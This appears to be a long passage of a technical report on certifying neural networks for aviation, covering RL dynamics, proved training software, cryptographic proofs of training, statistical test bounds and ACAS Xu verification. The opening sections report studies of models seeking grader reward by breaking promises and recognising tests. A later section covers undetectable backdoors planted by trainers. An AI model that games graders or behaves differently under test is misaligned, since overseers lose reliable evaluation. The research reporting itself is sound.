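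To distinguish reward seeking from concern for the developers' wishes, the researchers made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A model that cares about the developers' wishes should break the promise more often when the leadership wants the task finished, whereas a reward-seeking model should do so more often when the grader rewards finishing it.

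They applied this method to checkpoints (saved weights) from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model.

| Stage of the run | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing the task | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also grew on average in 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. It changed comparatively little when the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, so the run seems to have made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular. In another experiment, the researchers compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the cheating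 version.

The run was an experiment in building capabilities and included no safety training, so these numbers do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend was also stronger in some tests than in others. Fine-tuning on the documents changes the model that the researchers want to measure. Fine-tuning on either set made the early checkpoint break promises less often. Højmark and colleagues also found that models sometimes recognise such tests and adapt their answers.

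In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect by applying the method to Olmo 3, and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published weights from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a course project on a different model, so it does little to undermine the o3 result, but it is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning always makes models seek reward.

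If the o3 result is right, it poses a problem for qualifying training for intended function. Developers often try to correct a wrong habit by adding examples on which it scores badly. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts the grader will also score well on the new examples.

### How untargeted traits spread

Two groups have tried to explain mathematically why reinforcement learning strengthens behaviours that nobody set out to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow an equation that George Price developed in 1970 to describe how traits change under natural selection. Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, such as 1 if the answer follows a user's hint and 0 if it does not. Let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability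 before. Then:

change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s

Suppose that a model has four equally likely answers, and that the first two follow the hint. If the trait is 1 for answers that follow the hint and 0 for the others, its average is 0.5. A training step multiplies the four probabilities by 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8. The first two answers now have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.25, so the average rises by 0.05 to 0.55. This increase equals the covariance between the trait and the multipliers. The average can rise even if the grading did not depend on the hint, as long as answers that follow it happen to gain probability.

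Soubki and colleagues tested this on a language model with half a billion weights. The model answered arithmetic questions with four answer choices, and each prompt included another person's suggestion. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In different runs, the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. After 100 training updates, the researchers gave the models questions with wrong suggestions.

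Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time showed almost no such effect. This threshold makes sense because a model that cannot do the sum has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, so copying a suggestion that is right half the time doubles its score. The final change differed from the equation's estimate by less than 0.033.

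In this experiment, the grader made no mistakes and the training program worked correctly, yet the models learned to copy the suggestions in their prompts instead of calculating. The failure resembles that of the one-weight network that learned to triple its input when the requirement was to add four, except that here more data could have taught the correct rule. Training prompts with mostly wrong suggestions would have prevented the habit, but someone would first have had to think of testing for it.

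Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that the equation cannot forecast the course of a run. It requires the probabilities after each step, so it accounts only for changes that have already happened. The experiments also used small models.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues address the same question in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many situations, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis from a simplified mathematical model.

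If a training run spends 1,000 updates on one task, all of them can reinforce a trick that works only on that task. If it spends ten updates on each of 100 tasks, only ten can reinforce each specialised trick, while all 1,000 can reinforce a general strategy such as working out what the grader rewards. If this reasoning is right, adding variety to the training data, a common remedy for gaps in coverage, may encourage such a strategy, which is harder to detect than the gaps.

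### Runs that researchers could predict

The best experimental evidence for relying on training is that some aspects of it are fairly regular. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examines how weights change during reinforcement learning in eight language models with seven training algorithms. A single simple pattern of change accounted for more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning, and it grew in a nearly straight line. This made it possible to extrapolate from an early part of a run to its end, which made training up to 2.5 times as fast while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

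*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains a formula for how strongly one batch of training pushes a behaviour:

push = constant × (share of answers with the behaviour) × (average advantage of those answers)

An answer's advantage is how far its score is above the average for the same prompt, on a standardised scale. A behaviour that appears in 10% of answers with an advantage of 0.5 receives the same push as one that appears in 5% with an advantage of 1. The developers estimated the constant from one run. They then used measurements of the starting model to predict how much different parts of the reward would rise, and compared the predictions with the actual gains.

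These predictions mostly concern the quantity that training rewards, such as reasoning scores. The Beam developers also found that they could predict to some extent from the starting model which safety-related behaviours the final model would have, but that the frequency of these behaviours could change dramatically during reinforcement learning. Their predictions were more accurate when they included each behaviour's advantage, but the formula works only for behaviours that someone has named and can count in the model's answers. For example, a developer could not have used it to predict how often a model copies wrong suggestions without first thinking to count this.

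## What has been proved about training algorithms

An experiment covers only the runs it includes, whereas a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. CompCert's proof has already earned credit in place of some tests of compiled code, so it is reasonable to ask whether proofs about training could do the same. Some of these proofs concern the software that calculates gradients, others a single training run, and others the finished network. The proofs that come closest to addressing intended function are about the finished network, and most of them hold regardless of how it was trained.

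### Software with a proved gradient

In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) built a training system called Certigrad and proved that it calculates gradients correctly. They used Lean, a proof assistant like Coq, which checked CompCert's proof. In Lean, a developer writes the program, the theorem about it and the proof in one language, and a small checker confirms every step of the proof.

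Certigrad handles networks that make random choices while they calculate. Its theorem is that the gradients it returns are unbiased estimates, meaning that their average over the random choices equals the true gradient of the average loss. Suppose the true gradient is −16 and the program returns −20 or −12 with equal probability. Each estimate is off by 4, but their average is −16. A program that dropped a factor of 2 would return −10 or −6, which average −8, so its developer could not complete the proof.

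A failed proof can also show the developer what to fix. In one example, a programmer needs the gradient of log(1 + eˣ) and writes 1/(1 + eˣ). Lean reduces the proof to the false claim that this equals eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which is the correct gradient. Selsam and colleagues found two errors this way in their own code that stores intermediate results for reuse.

The theorem applies only if the parts of the network have unique names, the necessary gradients and integrals exist, and the order of differentiation and integration does not matter. The researchers wrote a program that tries to prove these conditions for a given model. They also assumed many basic facts of mathematics as axioms, which is risky because a single false axiom can make anything provable. For example, the axiom that x/x = 1, without the condition that x is not zero, gives 0 = 0 × (0/0) = (0 × 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1.

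The theorem is about exact real numbers. To run the program, the researchers used floating-point numbers instead, and they used an ordinary library called Eigen, which the proof does not cover, for the matrix arithmetic. They then trained a network that compresses and reconstructs images of handwritten digits. The loss fell as quickly as in TensorFlow, and each pass through the data took 7% longer. Much of this speed comes from Eigen, and the proof adds nothing to the running time.

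*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) covers many more kinds of network. Its main theorem on training is that backpropagation returns the exact derivative for any supported network, provided that the derivative rule for each single operation is correct. Backpropagation is the standard procedure that works backwards from the loss to find the gradient for every weight. The theorem needs extra conditions where no derivative exists, such as at zero for a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero.

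This theorem also assumes exact numbers, but TorchLean separately includes a model of 32-bit arithmetic down to the last bit, with a proof that its basic operations round correctly as long as no value overflows. With such a model, a company could define the one correct result of a training step. But calculating this way is very slow. One stage of an experiment with a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 seconds or so it took in ordinary Python software.

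TorchLean can call fast GPU routines, but the proof does not cover them. When developers have only tested that a routine matches its mathematical definition, George and colleagues treat the match as an assumption. These external routines also make DO-330 hard to apply to training.

Researchers have begun to prove GPU routines correct, including ones that AI systems write. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) translates a GPU routine and the matching PyTorch program into Lean and compares them using TorchLean's definitions. A second tool checks that the routine's parallel threads do not interfere with one another. The method relies on an automatic solver whose answers are not checked. *LARK* (2026) supplies each routine with a proof that Lean can recheck without LARK, and lists everything the user still has to trust. The list includes an AI-written definition of what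 the original PyTorch operations mean, which no proof covers.

If this work succeeds for all the routines that training uses, it could replace much of the testing that DO-330 requires for external components. The credit would still be only for correct calculation, because a theorem about gradients holds for any data set, even one that represents the task poorly.

### Cryptographic proofs of a training run

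A trainer can prove that one training run was correct without proving that the training program is always correct. In a cryptographic proof of training, the trainer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the data and weights without revealing them. The trainer then supplies a proof that a stated training procedure produces these weights from these data. A false claim has only a negligible chance of passing, assuming that certain mathematical problems are too hard for the trainer to solve. The person who checks the proof does not have to trust the trainer, the training program or the chips.

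The check can be much shorter than the training because it relies on random questions. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a common method called sumcheck. Suppose the trainer claims to know the sum of 2²⁰ numbers, about a million. The checker asks 20 random questions in turn instead of adding the numbers up, and each answer halves the number of terms still in doubt. A trainer who starts with a false sum has to keep giving false answers that are consistent with each other, and will almost certainly fail. Each number in a matrix product is a sum of this kind, and matrix products make up most of the work in training.

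*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) applied such proofs to logistic regression, a simple model with one layer of weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) extended them to an image network. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covered a form of fine-tuning in which a large language model stays fixed and only a small set of added weights changes. Its proof includes the network's outputs, the gradients and the updates. The times below come from different computers, so they give only a rough idea of how much computation the proofs need.

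| Source | What the trainer proves | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Training of a logistic regression model | Almost an hour of preparation, then under 10 minutes |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | One training step on 16 images, for a network with 10 million weights | 15 minutes |
| Liao and colleagues | One fine-tuning step, for models with 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes |

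Checking a proof takes far less time than producing one. In the system of Abbaszadeh and colleagues, checking takes 130 milliseconds, and the proof occupies 1.63 megabytes however many steps the run has. At 15 minutes a step, producing the proof for a run of 50,000 steps would take about 17 months if the steps were proved one after another. For fine-tuning, Xia and colleagues report that proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it.

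The large amount of computation needed to prove a training step has been attributed partly to the arithmetic. Proofs use whole numbers with special rules, while AI chips are built for short floating-point numbers. The trainer also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, these values and the related data take up about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory, so the proving program must process the layers one at a time.

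An aircraft maker would usually have a less demanding option than a cryptographic proof, because an auditor with access to the data can replay the steps of a reproducible run such as OPEN-1B's. Cryptographic proofs are more useful when the trainer wants to keep the data or weights secret. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the ZkAudit system lets auditors ask further questions about the committed data and weights after the trainer has proved the run. An authority could perhaps ask how many training images were tagged as foggy without seeing any of them, although it would still have to trust that the tags were correct.

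Existing proof systems round the numbers first and prove that the rounded calculation was done correctly, so they do not directly show that the result is close to the exact one. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof system in which both the prover and the checker calculate approximately. The checker accepts an output within a small distance of the exact result, and rejects with high probability one that is further away than a second, larger distance. A tester needs a similar tolerance for a single training step. But the precision the theorem requires grows with the number of operations that must be done in sequence, which is very large for a complete training run.

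*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) points out that a trainer who chooses the random seed can bias the model and still prove that every step was correct. In the example with two airspeed sensors, the trainer could try different starting weights until one run produced a model that ignored the second sensor.

They address this by proving that the finished weights lie within a stated distance of the best possible ones, instead of proving the run itself. Like the earlier check on the length of the remaining gradient, this works only when the loss is bowl-shaped.

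Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, also leave out the training steps, but for large language models. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the trainer cannot tune the model to them. The trainer then proves the committed model's score on those texts. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the parts of the calculation that they measured took 131 seconds, and this time does not depend on how long the model was trained. They call this a proof of training, but in DO-178C's terms it is output verification supported by a cryptographic proof.

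### How many test cases a guarantee needs

Statistics offers guarantees about a network's behaviour on inputs that nobody has tested. The simplest is Hoeffding's bound. Suppose that testers draw n cases independently from the conditions of operation, and that nobody used these cases to develop the network. The chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than e is then at most 2 × exp(−2ne²). To keep this chance below d, the testers need

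n ≥ ln(2/d) / (2e²)

For e = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the formula gives ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 test cases. If a network gets 3% of them wrong, the testers can state with 95% confidence that its true error rate is between 2% and 4%. Reducing e to 0.001 requires a hundred times as many cases, about 1.84 million.

The formula does not depend on how training found the weights, which Cima and colleagues noted is true of most such guarantees. Held-out tests, which use data kept from the developers, are therefore output verification, and any certification credit from them applies to the network that passed.

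A bound can also be based on the error on the training data, but it must then account for the fact that training fits the weights to those data. One way is to require the bound to hold for every possible setting of the weights at once. A small network with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ settings, so the 2 in the formula becomes 2 × 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ and the number of examples needed rises from 18,400 to about 28 million. A detector with 100 million such weights would need almost 3 trillion examples. Held-out tests avoid this problem because the weights are fixed before the tests begin.

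In *Certifying the True Error*, Bagnall and Stewart (2019) present MLCert, for which they proved generalisation bounds in Coq. A machine has therefore checked the reasoning from measured error to expected error. Developers can write a learning procedure in Coq and turn it into a program that runs, or they can import a network trained elsewhere. Bagnall and Stewart imported networks that they had trained in TensorFlow to read handwritten characters. They did not have to prove anything about TensorFlow, because the bounds hold for whatever weights it produced. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same source as future inputs, which no proof assistant can check because it is a fact about the world.

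### Very small failure probabilities

For rare failures, testers can work more efficiently by asking how many trials in a row must succeed. If a network fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when n is 3/p. So after 3/p trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is no higher than p, a result known as the rule of three.

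| Failure probability to show | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | 300,000 |
| 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | 3 billion |

A single failure raises the required number by more than half, to about 4.7/p.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, give a runway detector a target of at most one failure in 10,000 approaches, at Level C. Their company's cargo airline made more than 400 flights a week, so at one approach per flight, recording the 30,000 approaches needed to test this target would take about 75 weeks, which is slow but possible. At the same rate, testing a target of one failure in a billion would take over 140,000 years.

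The actual test set had 3,488 images from nine flights. Even if the detector had passed on every image and each image were an independent trial, the rule of three would bound the failure probability at about 9 in 10,000. But images from the same landing are very similar. If each flight counts as one trial, nine flights without a failure show only that the failure probability is below about 28%.

Durand and colleagues therefore used a simulator to estimate the failure probability. Their algorithm picks simulated approaches likely to be informative, fits a simple model of where the detector fails, and weights each condition by how often it should occur. In a demonstration they deliberately stopped early, it estimated 58 failures in 10,000 approaches, far above the target. They suggest that a company in this position could improve the detector or use it only within two nautical miles of the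 runway. The method needs far fewer trials than the rule of three, but its result depends on the simulator and the fitted model. The demonstration varied only the distance and the angle of approach.

One view is that a certification case needs traceable records of the finished network and the test data, while records of the training data are good practice but perhaps less critical. EASA's position is that a failure probability is necessary but not sufficient.

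The billion-to-one figure is a target for catastrophic failures of an aircraft system, which may contain backup equipment and monitors, and does not apply to a single program inside it. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to any software level, partly because nobody can measure rates that small.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long the measurement would take. If the probability of failure in a ten-hour flight is 10⁻⁹, the average time to the first failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. That is more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. For a system that handled only one input a day, the wait would be about 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so their testing can't be sped up this way.

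They also considered whether a record of fixing bugs could replace the wait. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Using two dissimilar programs does not solve the problem either. If each fails once in 1,000 trials and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million trials. But Butler and Finelli object that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 million trials to confirm that rate directly. The same objection applies to the runway sign team's design for Level C, in which a monitor compares two separately trained networks. The second network may well make the system safer,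 but testers cannot work out how often both networks fail together by simply multiplying their failure rates.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence, including good engineering practice and models of a system's structure. Combining such evidence supports stronger claims than testing alone, but they are still not strong enough. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that prior testing cannot give a low enough bound for avionics. The general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing even for its most critical systems, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

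All these calculations assume representative trials. Suppose one approach in a thousand is in fog and a detector always fails in fog. Its failure probability is then at least one in a thousand. If the testers recorded only clear days, the detector could still pass 300,000 trials in a row, and the rule of three would put its failure probability a hundred times too low.

Statistical guarantees are most useful for networks that have modest reliability targets and are monitored in operation. They cannot justify dropping tests of the network, because they are derived from the results of those tests.

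### Networks that come with a certificate

Developers can also change the training so that the resulting network is easier to check. Certified robust training aims to produce networks whose answers provably stay the same when an input changes slightly.

One method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The unit described earlier computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, which is 5.5 for inputs of 3 and 1. If each input may be off by up to 0.1, the lowest possible output is 2 × 2.9 − 1.1 + 0.5 = 5.2 and the highest is 5.8. A program can repeat this for every layer and check whether any value in the final range would change the network's answer.

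The ranges are safe but often too wide. If x lies between 2.9 and 3.1, then x − x is always 0, but the method treats the two as separate numbers and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This extra width builds up over many layers until the check proves nothing. Certified training counters this by calculating the loss from the worst value in the range. This steers training towards weights that keep the ranges narrow, but usually makes the network somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

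A separate checker does the final proof, so nobody has to trust the training program. If training went wrong, the checker fails to certify some inputs. George and colleagues demonstrated such a checker in Lean on a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 64 inputs. The classifier was right on 349 of 360 test images, and the checker certified 318 of them against changes of up to 0.02 in every input, taking about 0.03 milliseconds each. Larger networks are harder to certify. On 30 problems with another digit network, the simple range method proved none and the best method that ran entirely in Lean proved six.

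Each certificate covers one image and inputs close to it. It does not show that the network's answer for that image was right or that the network will recognise a new runway. Durand and colleagues add that most such methods consider small changes to individual pixels, which can represent sensor noise but not a change in brightness across the whole image.

A constrained architecture can guarantee some of a network's properties before training starts. Suppose the developers of the two-sensor network train two numbers, a and b, and compute the network's weights from them as a²/(a² + b²) and b²/(a² + b²), with a guard against a and b both being zero. The weights are then never negative and always add up to 1, so the displayed speed always lies between the two readings. If ice blocks one sensor at 250 knots, the display may show anything from 0 to 250 knots, but never the −625 or 875 of the earlier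 example.

This holds for every data set, every random seed and every bug in the training program, as long as the code on the aircraft computes the weights in this way. Other designs limit how fast an output can change, or ensure that it never falls when a certain input rises. For such a property, proof can replace both qualification of the training program and tests of the trained network. But the property has to be simple enough to build into the design. The constrained network can still show 0 knots when the first sensor freezes, and no known architecture guarantees that a network will find runways.

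In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum (2024) train a model to give a proof along with each answer. One task is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 12 and 18, the model might answer 6 and add that 6 = 18 − 12. A checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 12 and 18 also divides their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

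A suitable checker has little or no chance of accepting a wrong answer on any input, however badly the training went. Training affects only how often the model finds a proof that the checker accepts, and the system needs a safe response for when it doesn't find one. The approach works only for tasks whose answers a simple program can check, and no such program exists for checking whether an image shows a runway. A monitor can test whether the four corners a detector reports form a plausible runway shape, but a wrong answer may pass.

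### Trust in whoever trains the network

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can give a network hidden behaviour that no feasible amount of testing its inputs and outputs will reveal.

This is consistent with the statistical bounds. If inputs in operation come from the same source as the tests, the hidden behaviour will almost never appear, and the measured error rate is still right. The bounds fail when someone who knows about the behaviour chooses inputs to trigger it. The theorem also concerns deliberate tampering, whereas tool qualification is mainly about mistakes, which nobody has designed to escape testing.

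It does mean that output verification by testing is not enough if a company cannot trust whoever trained its network. Even companies that do their own training may have to trust others, because they often start from published weights. Durand and colleagues did so for their runway detector, and they recommend keeping the same records for these weights as for a company's own. A replay or a cryptographic proof would help by tying the weights to a training recipe that reviewers can inspect, but a trainer who chose the data and the seed would still have some influence over the result. Guarantees that hold for every input are safer against a dishonest trainer. Such a trainer could choose any a and b for the constrained airspeed network, and the displayed airspeed would still stay between the two readings.

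## Case studies of networks verified after training

A company that does not trust its training program has to get all its assurance from the finished network. How much it can get depends largely on whether anyone can state the right output for every input. This is possible for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, whose networks replace a table of answers, but not for a system that finds airport signs in camera images.

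### Full coverage from one test

In conventional software, measuring which code the tests execute can reveal a missing test. Suppose the airspeed software has a branch that runs only below 60 knots. If no test uses a speed that low, the coverage tool reports that the branch was never executed.

A network's code has hardly any such branches. The code for a single unit, shown earlier, has two lines. The first computes a weighted sum, and the second replaces a negative result with zero. An inference program can run those lines in a loop for every unit, with different weights each time. On almost any input, some sums are negative and others positive, so one run executes both lines and takes the decision both ways. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage. If the network mistakes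 a billboard for a runway sign, a coverage tool won't reveal the mistake, because no separate line of code produces it.

Some researchers measure how well tests cover a network's units instead of its code, for example by counting how many units the tests have made positive at least once. A few varied inputs may satisfy that measure. Covering every combination of positive and zero units would require too many tests, since 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Dmitriev and colleagues list coverage measures for networks among the ideas they are evaluating, but say someone still has to work out how the measures relate to the software levels.

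### A table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu is meant to keep drones from colliding with other aircraft. Once a second, it takes in the distance and direction to an intruder, the intruder's relative heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, and its previous advisory. It then gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

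The designers calculated scores for the advisories in advance, for a grid of situations, and stored them in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a concern for certified avionics hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 networks to reproduce the scores, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of separation. Each network has five inputs, 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights. At four bytes per weight, all 45 fit into about 2.3 megabytes.

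Pagetti (2022) calls this the "simplest situation" for certifying a network, because the network replaces something whose correct outputs are already known. The ACAS Xu table specifies the correct output across the whole operational design domain, except between grid points, whereas no set of images can do so for a runway detector.

### How Reluplex searches for a violation

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks should have and built a program, Reluplex, to check them, rather than comparing the networks with the table directly. To prove a property, Reluplex looks for an input that violates it. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range, including untested ones.

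The weighted sums alone would be easy to handle, because standard methods solve large systems of linear equations and inequalities. The units that replace negative numbers with zero make the problem hard. Each behaves in one of two ways, so a program that tried every combination would face up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex avoids most of them by temporarily allowing values that violate the replacement rule and correcting them as it goes.

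Take a network with one input x and two units, which calculate max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The network adds the two results. Can an input between 0 and 1 give an output of at least 0.5? Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and proceeds as follows:

1. The output is too small, so it raises the output to 0.5.
2. The two results must add up to the output, so it sets the first unit's result to 0.5.
3. The first unit now breaks its rule, because its incoming value is still 0. Reluplex raises that value to 0.5, which makes x equal to 0.5.
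4. The second unit receives −0.5 and correctly gives 0, so everything fits.

The answer is yes, with x = 0.5, and the program found it without considering any unit's two cases separately. If several repairs to the same unit fail, the program splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit's incoming value is positive and one where it is negative. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

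| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit (a low score is good) | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
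| With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False |
| Four further properties, each for one region of inputs | 1 each | Proved |

The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so even a distant intruder may not make them switch to "clear of conflict", and the property did not account for this bias. Engineers therefore have to validate the properties they give a verifier, just as they validate other requirements. The failure after "weak left" was a real error, in which the network's output did not match the table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

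This is much stronger evidence than a test result, but it applies to only ten properties. A network could satisfy all ten and still give a bad advisory in a situation they don't cover.

### Keeping the table where the proof fails

Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, closed that gap by treating the table as the requirement. They wanted their networks to memorise the table, so they trained them on all of it and measured accuracy on the same data. This would be bad practice for most tasks, because a network can memorise its examples and fail on new ones.

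They then divided the input space into boxes with table entries at the corners. A network passes on a box if every advisory it can give anywhere inside the box is one the table gives for that box. If the table gives "weak left" at some corners and "clear of conflict" at others, the network may give either, but a single point with "strong right" makes it fail. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives only one advisory, so the network must give that advisory everywhere in the box.

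A tool called DeepPoly processed the boxes in about 15 minutes. It calculates ranges that may be too wide, so it can prove that a box passes but not that one fails. Two exact tools, Reluplex and Planet, then ran on the remaining boxes for 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network.

The aircraft carries the networks, a list of the boxes that failed, and the part of the table that covers those boxes. Each second, a small check module finds the box that matches the current situation. If the network passed on that box, the system uses the network's advisory; otherwise, it uses the table. The failed boxes need roughly a tenth as much memory as the networks.

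With this design, nobody has to trust the training program. If a bug or a bad random seed produced a worse network, more boxes would fail and the stored part of the table would grow and use more memory, but the advisories would still agree with the table. The company would have to trust the verifiers, the check module and the code that runs the network, but these all have exact specifications.

The demonstration covered only aircraft at the same altitude, with both speeds fixed at values that Damour and colleagues describe as the worst case most of the time. That left 304,000 boxes. Covering all the speeds in the table would take about 36.8 million, or 121 times as many. At the same rate, the slow tools would need at least eight months on the same computer, though several computers could share the work.

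Besides the proofs, the team prepared an argument of 120 linked claims and pieces of evidence for the certification authority, and ran simulations comparing the new system with the original table. A later paper, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, organizes this kind of argument into patterns based on the draft aviation standard for machine learning.

### Agreement with the table and actual collisions

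According to Pagetti (2023), ACAS Xu is intended to keep the intruder out of a protected zone around the aircraft. A network that agrees with the table achieves this only if the table is good enough. Checking for collisions also requires following the aircraft over many seconds, because each advisory changes the situation in which the next one is issued.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether the 45 networks could allow a near collision. They made assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards second by second from every possible near collision (less than 500 feet of horizontal separation and no vertical separation) to see whether the aircraft could have got there from outside the system's range of about 10 nautical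 miles.

Rounding the positions, speeds and headings that the networks receive made the search finite. A network with rounded inputs behaves like a large table, so a computer can run it on every relevant combination of inputs. This works for a network of any size or design, as long as it has few inputs.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and collisions also occurred with the original, unrounded networks. In one case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but this was too late. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

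Random simulation would have been a poor way to find these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the system. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch averaged 17 collisions. When their vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none.

The networks were an early prototype, and compression may not have caused every collision. A perfect copy of the table might also turn too late if it reacts only once the intruder is in range. The hybrid design would reproduce such a fault, just as a qualified code generator copies a design fault into the code. Under narrower operating conditions, with an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved in 32 minutes that the system with rounded inputs never comes too close to an intruder.

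Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe a simpler network of this kind in that company's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests altitudes to the pilot. The compact network replaces an algorithm that needs a lot of computation. The FAA has approved a paper setting out how Collins can show compliance, based on the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. The function is at Level D, and the pilot can ignore its suggestions.

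### Finding signs at an airport

No table lists the correct outputs for the runway sign network of Dmitriev and colleagues. The network takes a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 numbers with 256 possible values each. The number of possible images has more than 118,000 digits, and nobody can say in advance which images show a sign.

The system uses YOLO v2, a standard object detector, to draw a box around each sign and classify it as a mandatory instruction or as information. Ordinary text-recognition software then reads the text inside the box. Dmitriev and colleagues consider three uses for the same network, which need different software levels.

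| Use | What the system does | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| Flight bag | Reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them | D |
| Safety monitor | Warns the pilot about signs such as "do not enter", then brakes if the pilot does not react | C |
| Autonomy | Supplies signs and locations to the controls of an aircraft without a pilot | B or A |

They showed how the flight bag version can meet the Level D objectives for development and verification. For Level C, they rely on the design described earlier, in which a monitor compares two different networks. For the autonomous version, they have only a list of ideas to evaluate. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II* (Schumann, 2022) presented a workflow for Levels C and D to the group drafting the aviation standard.

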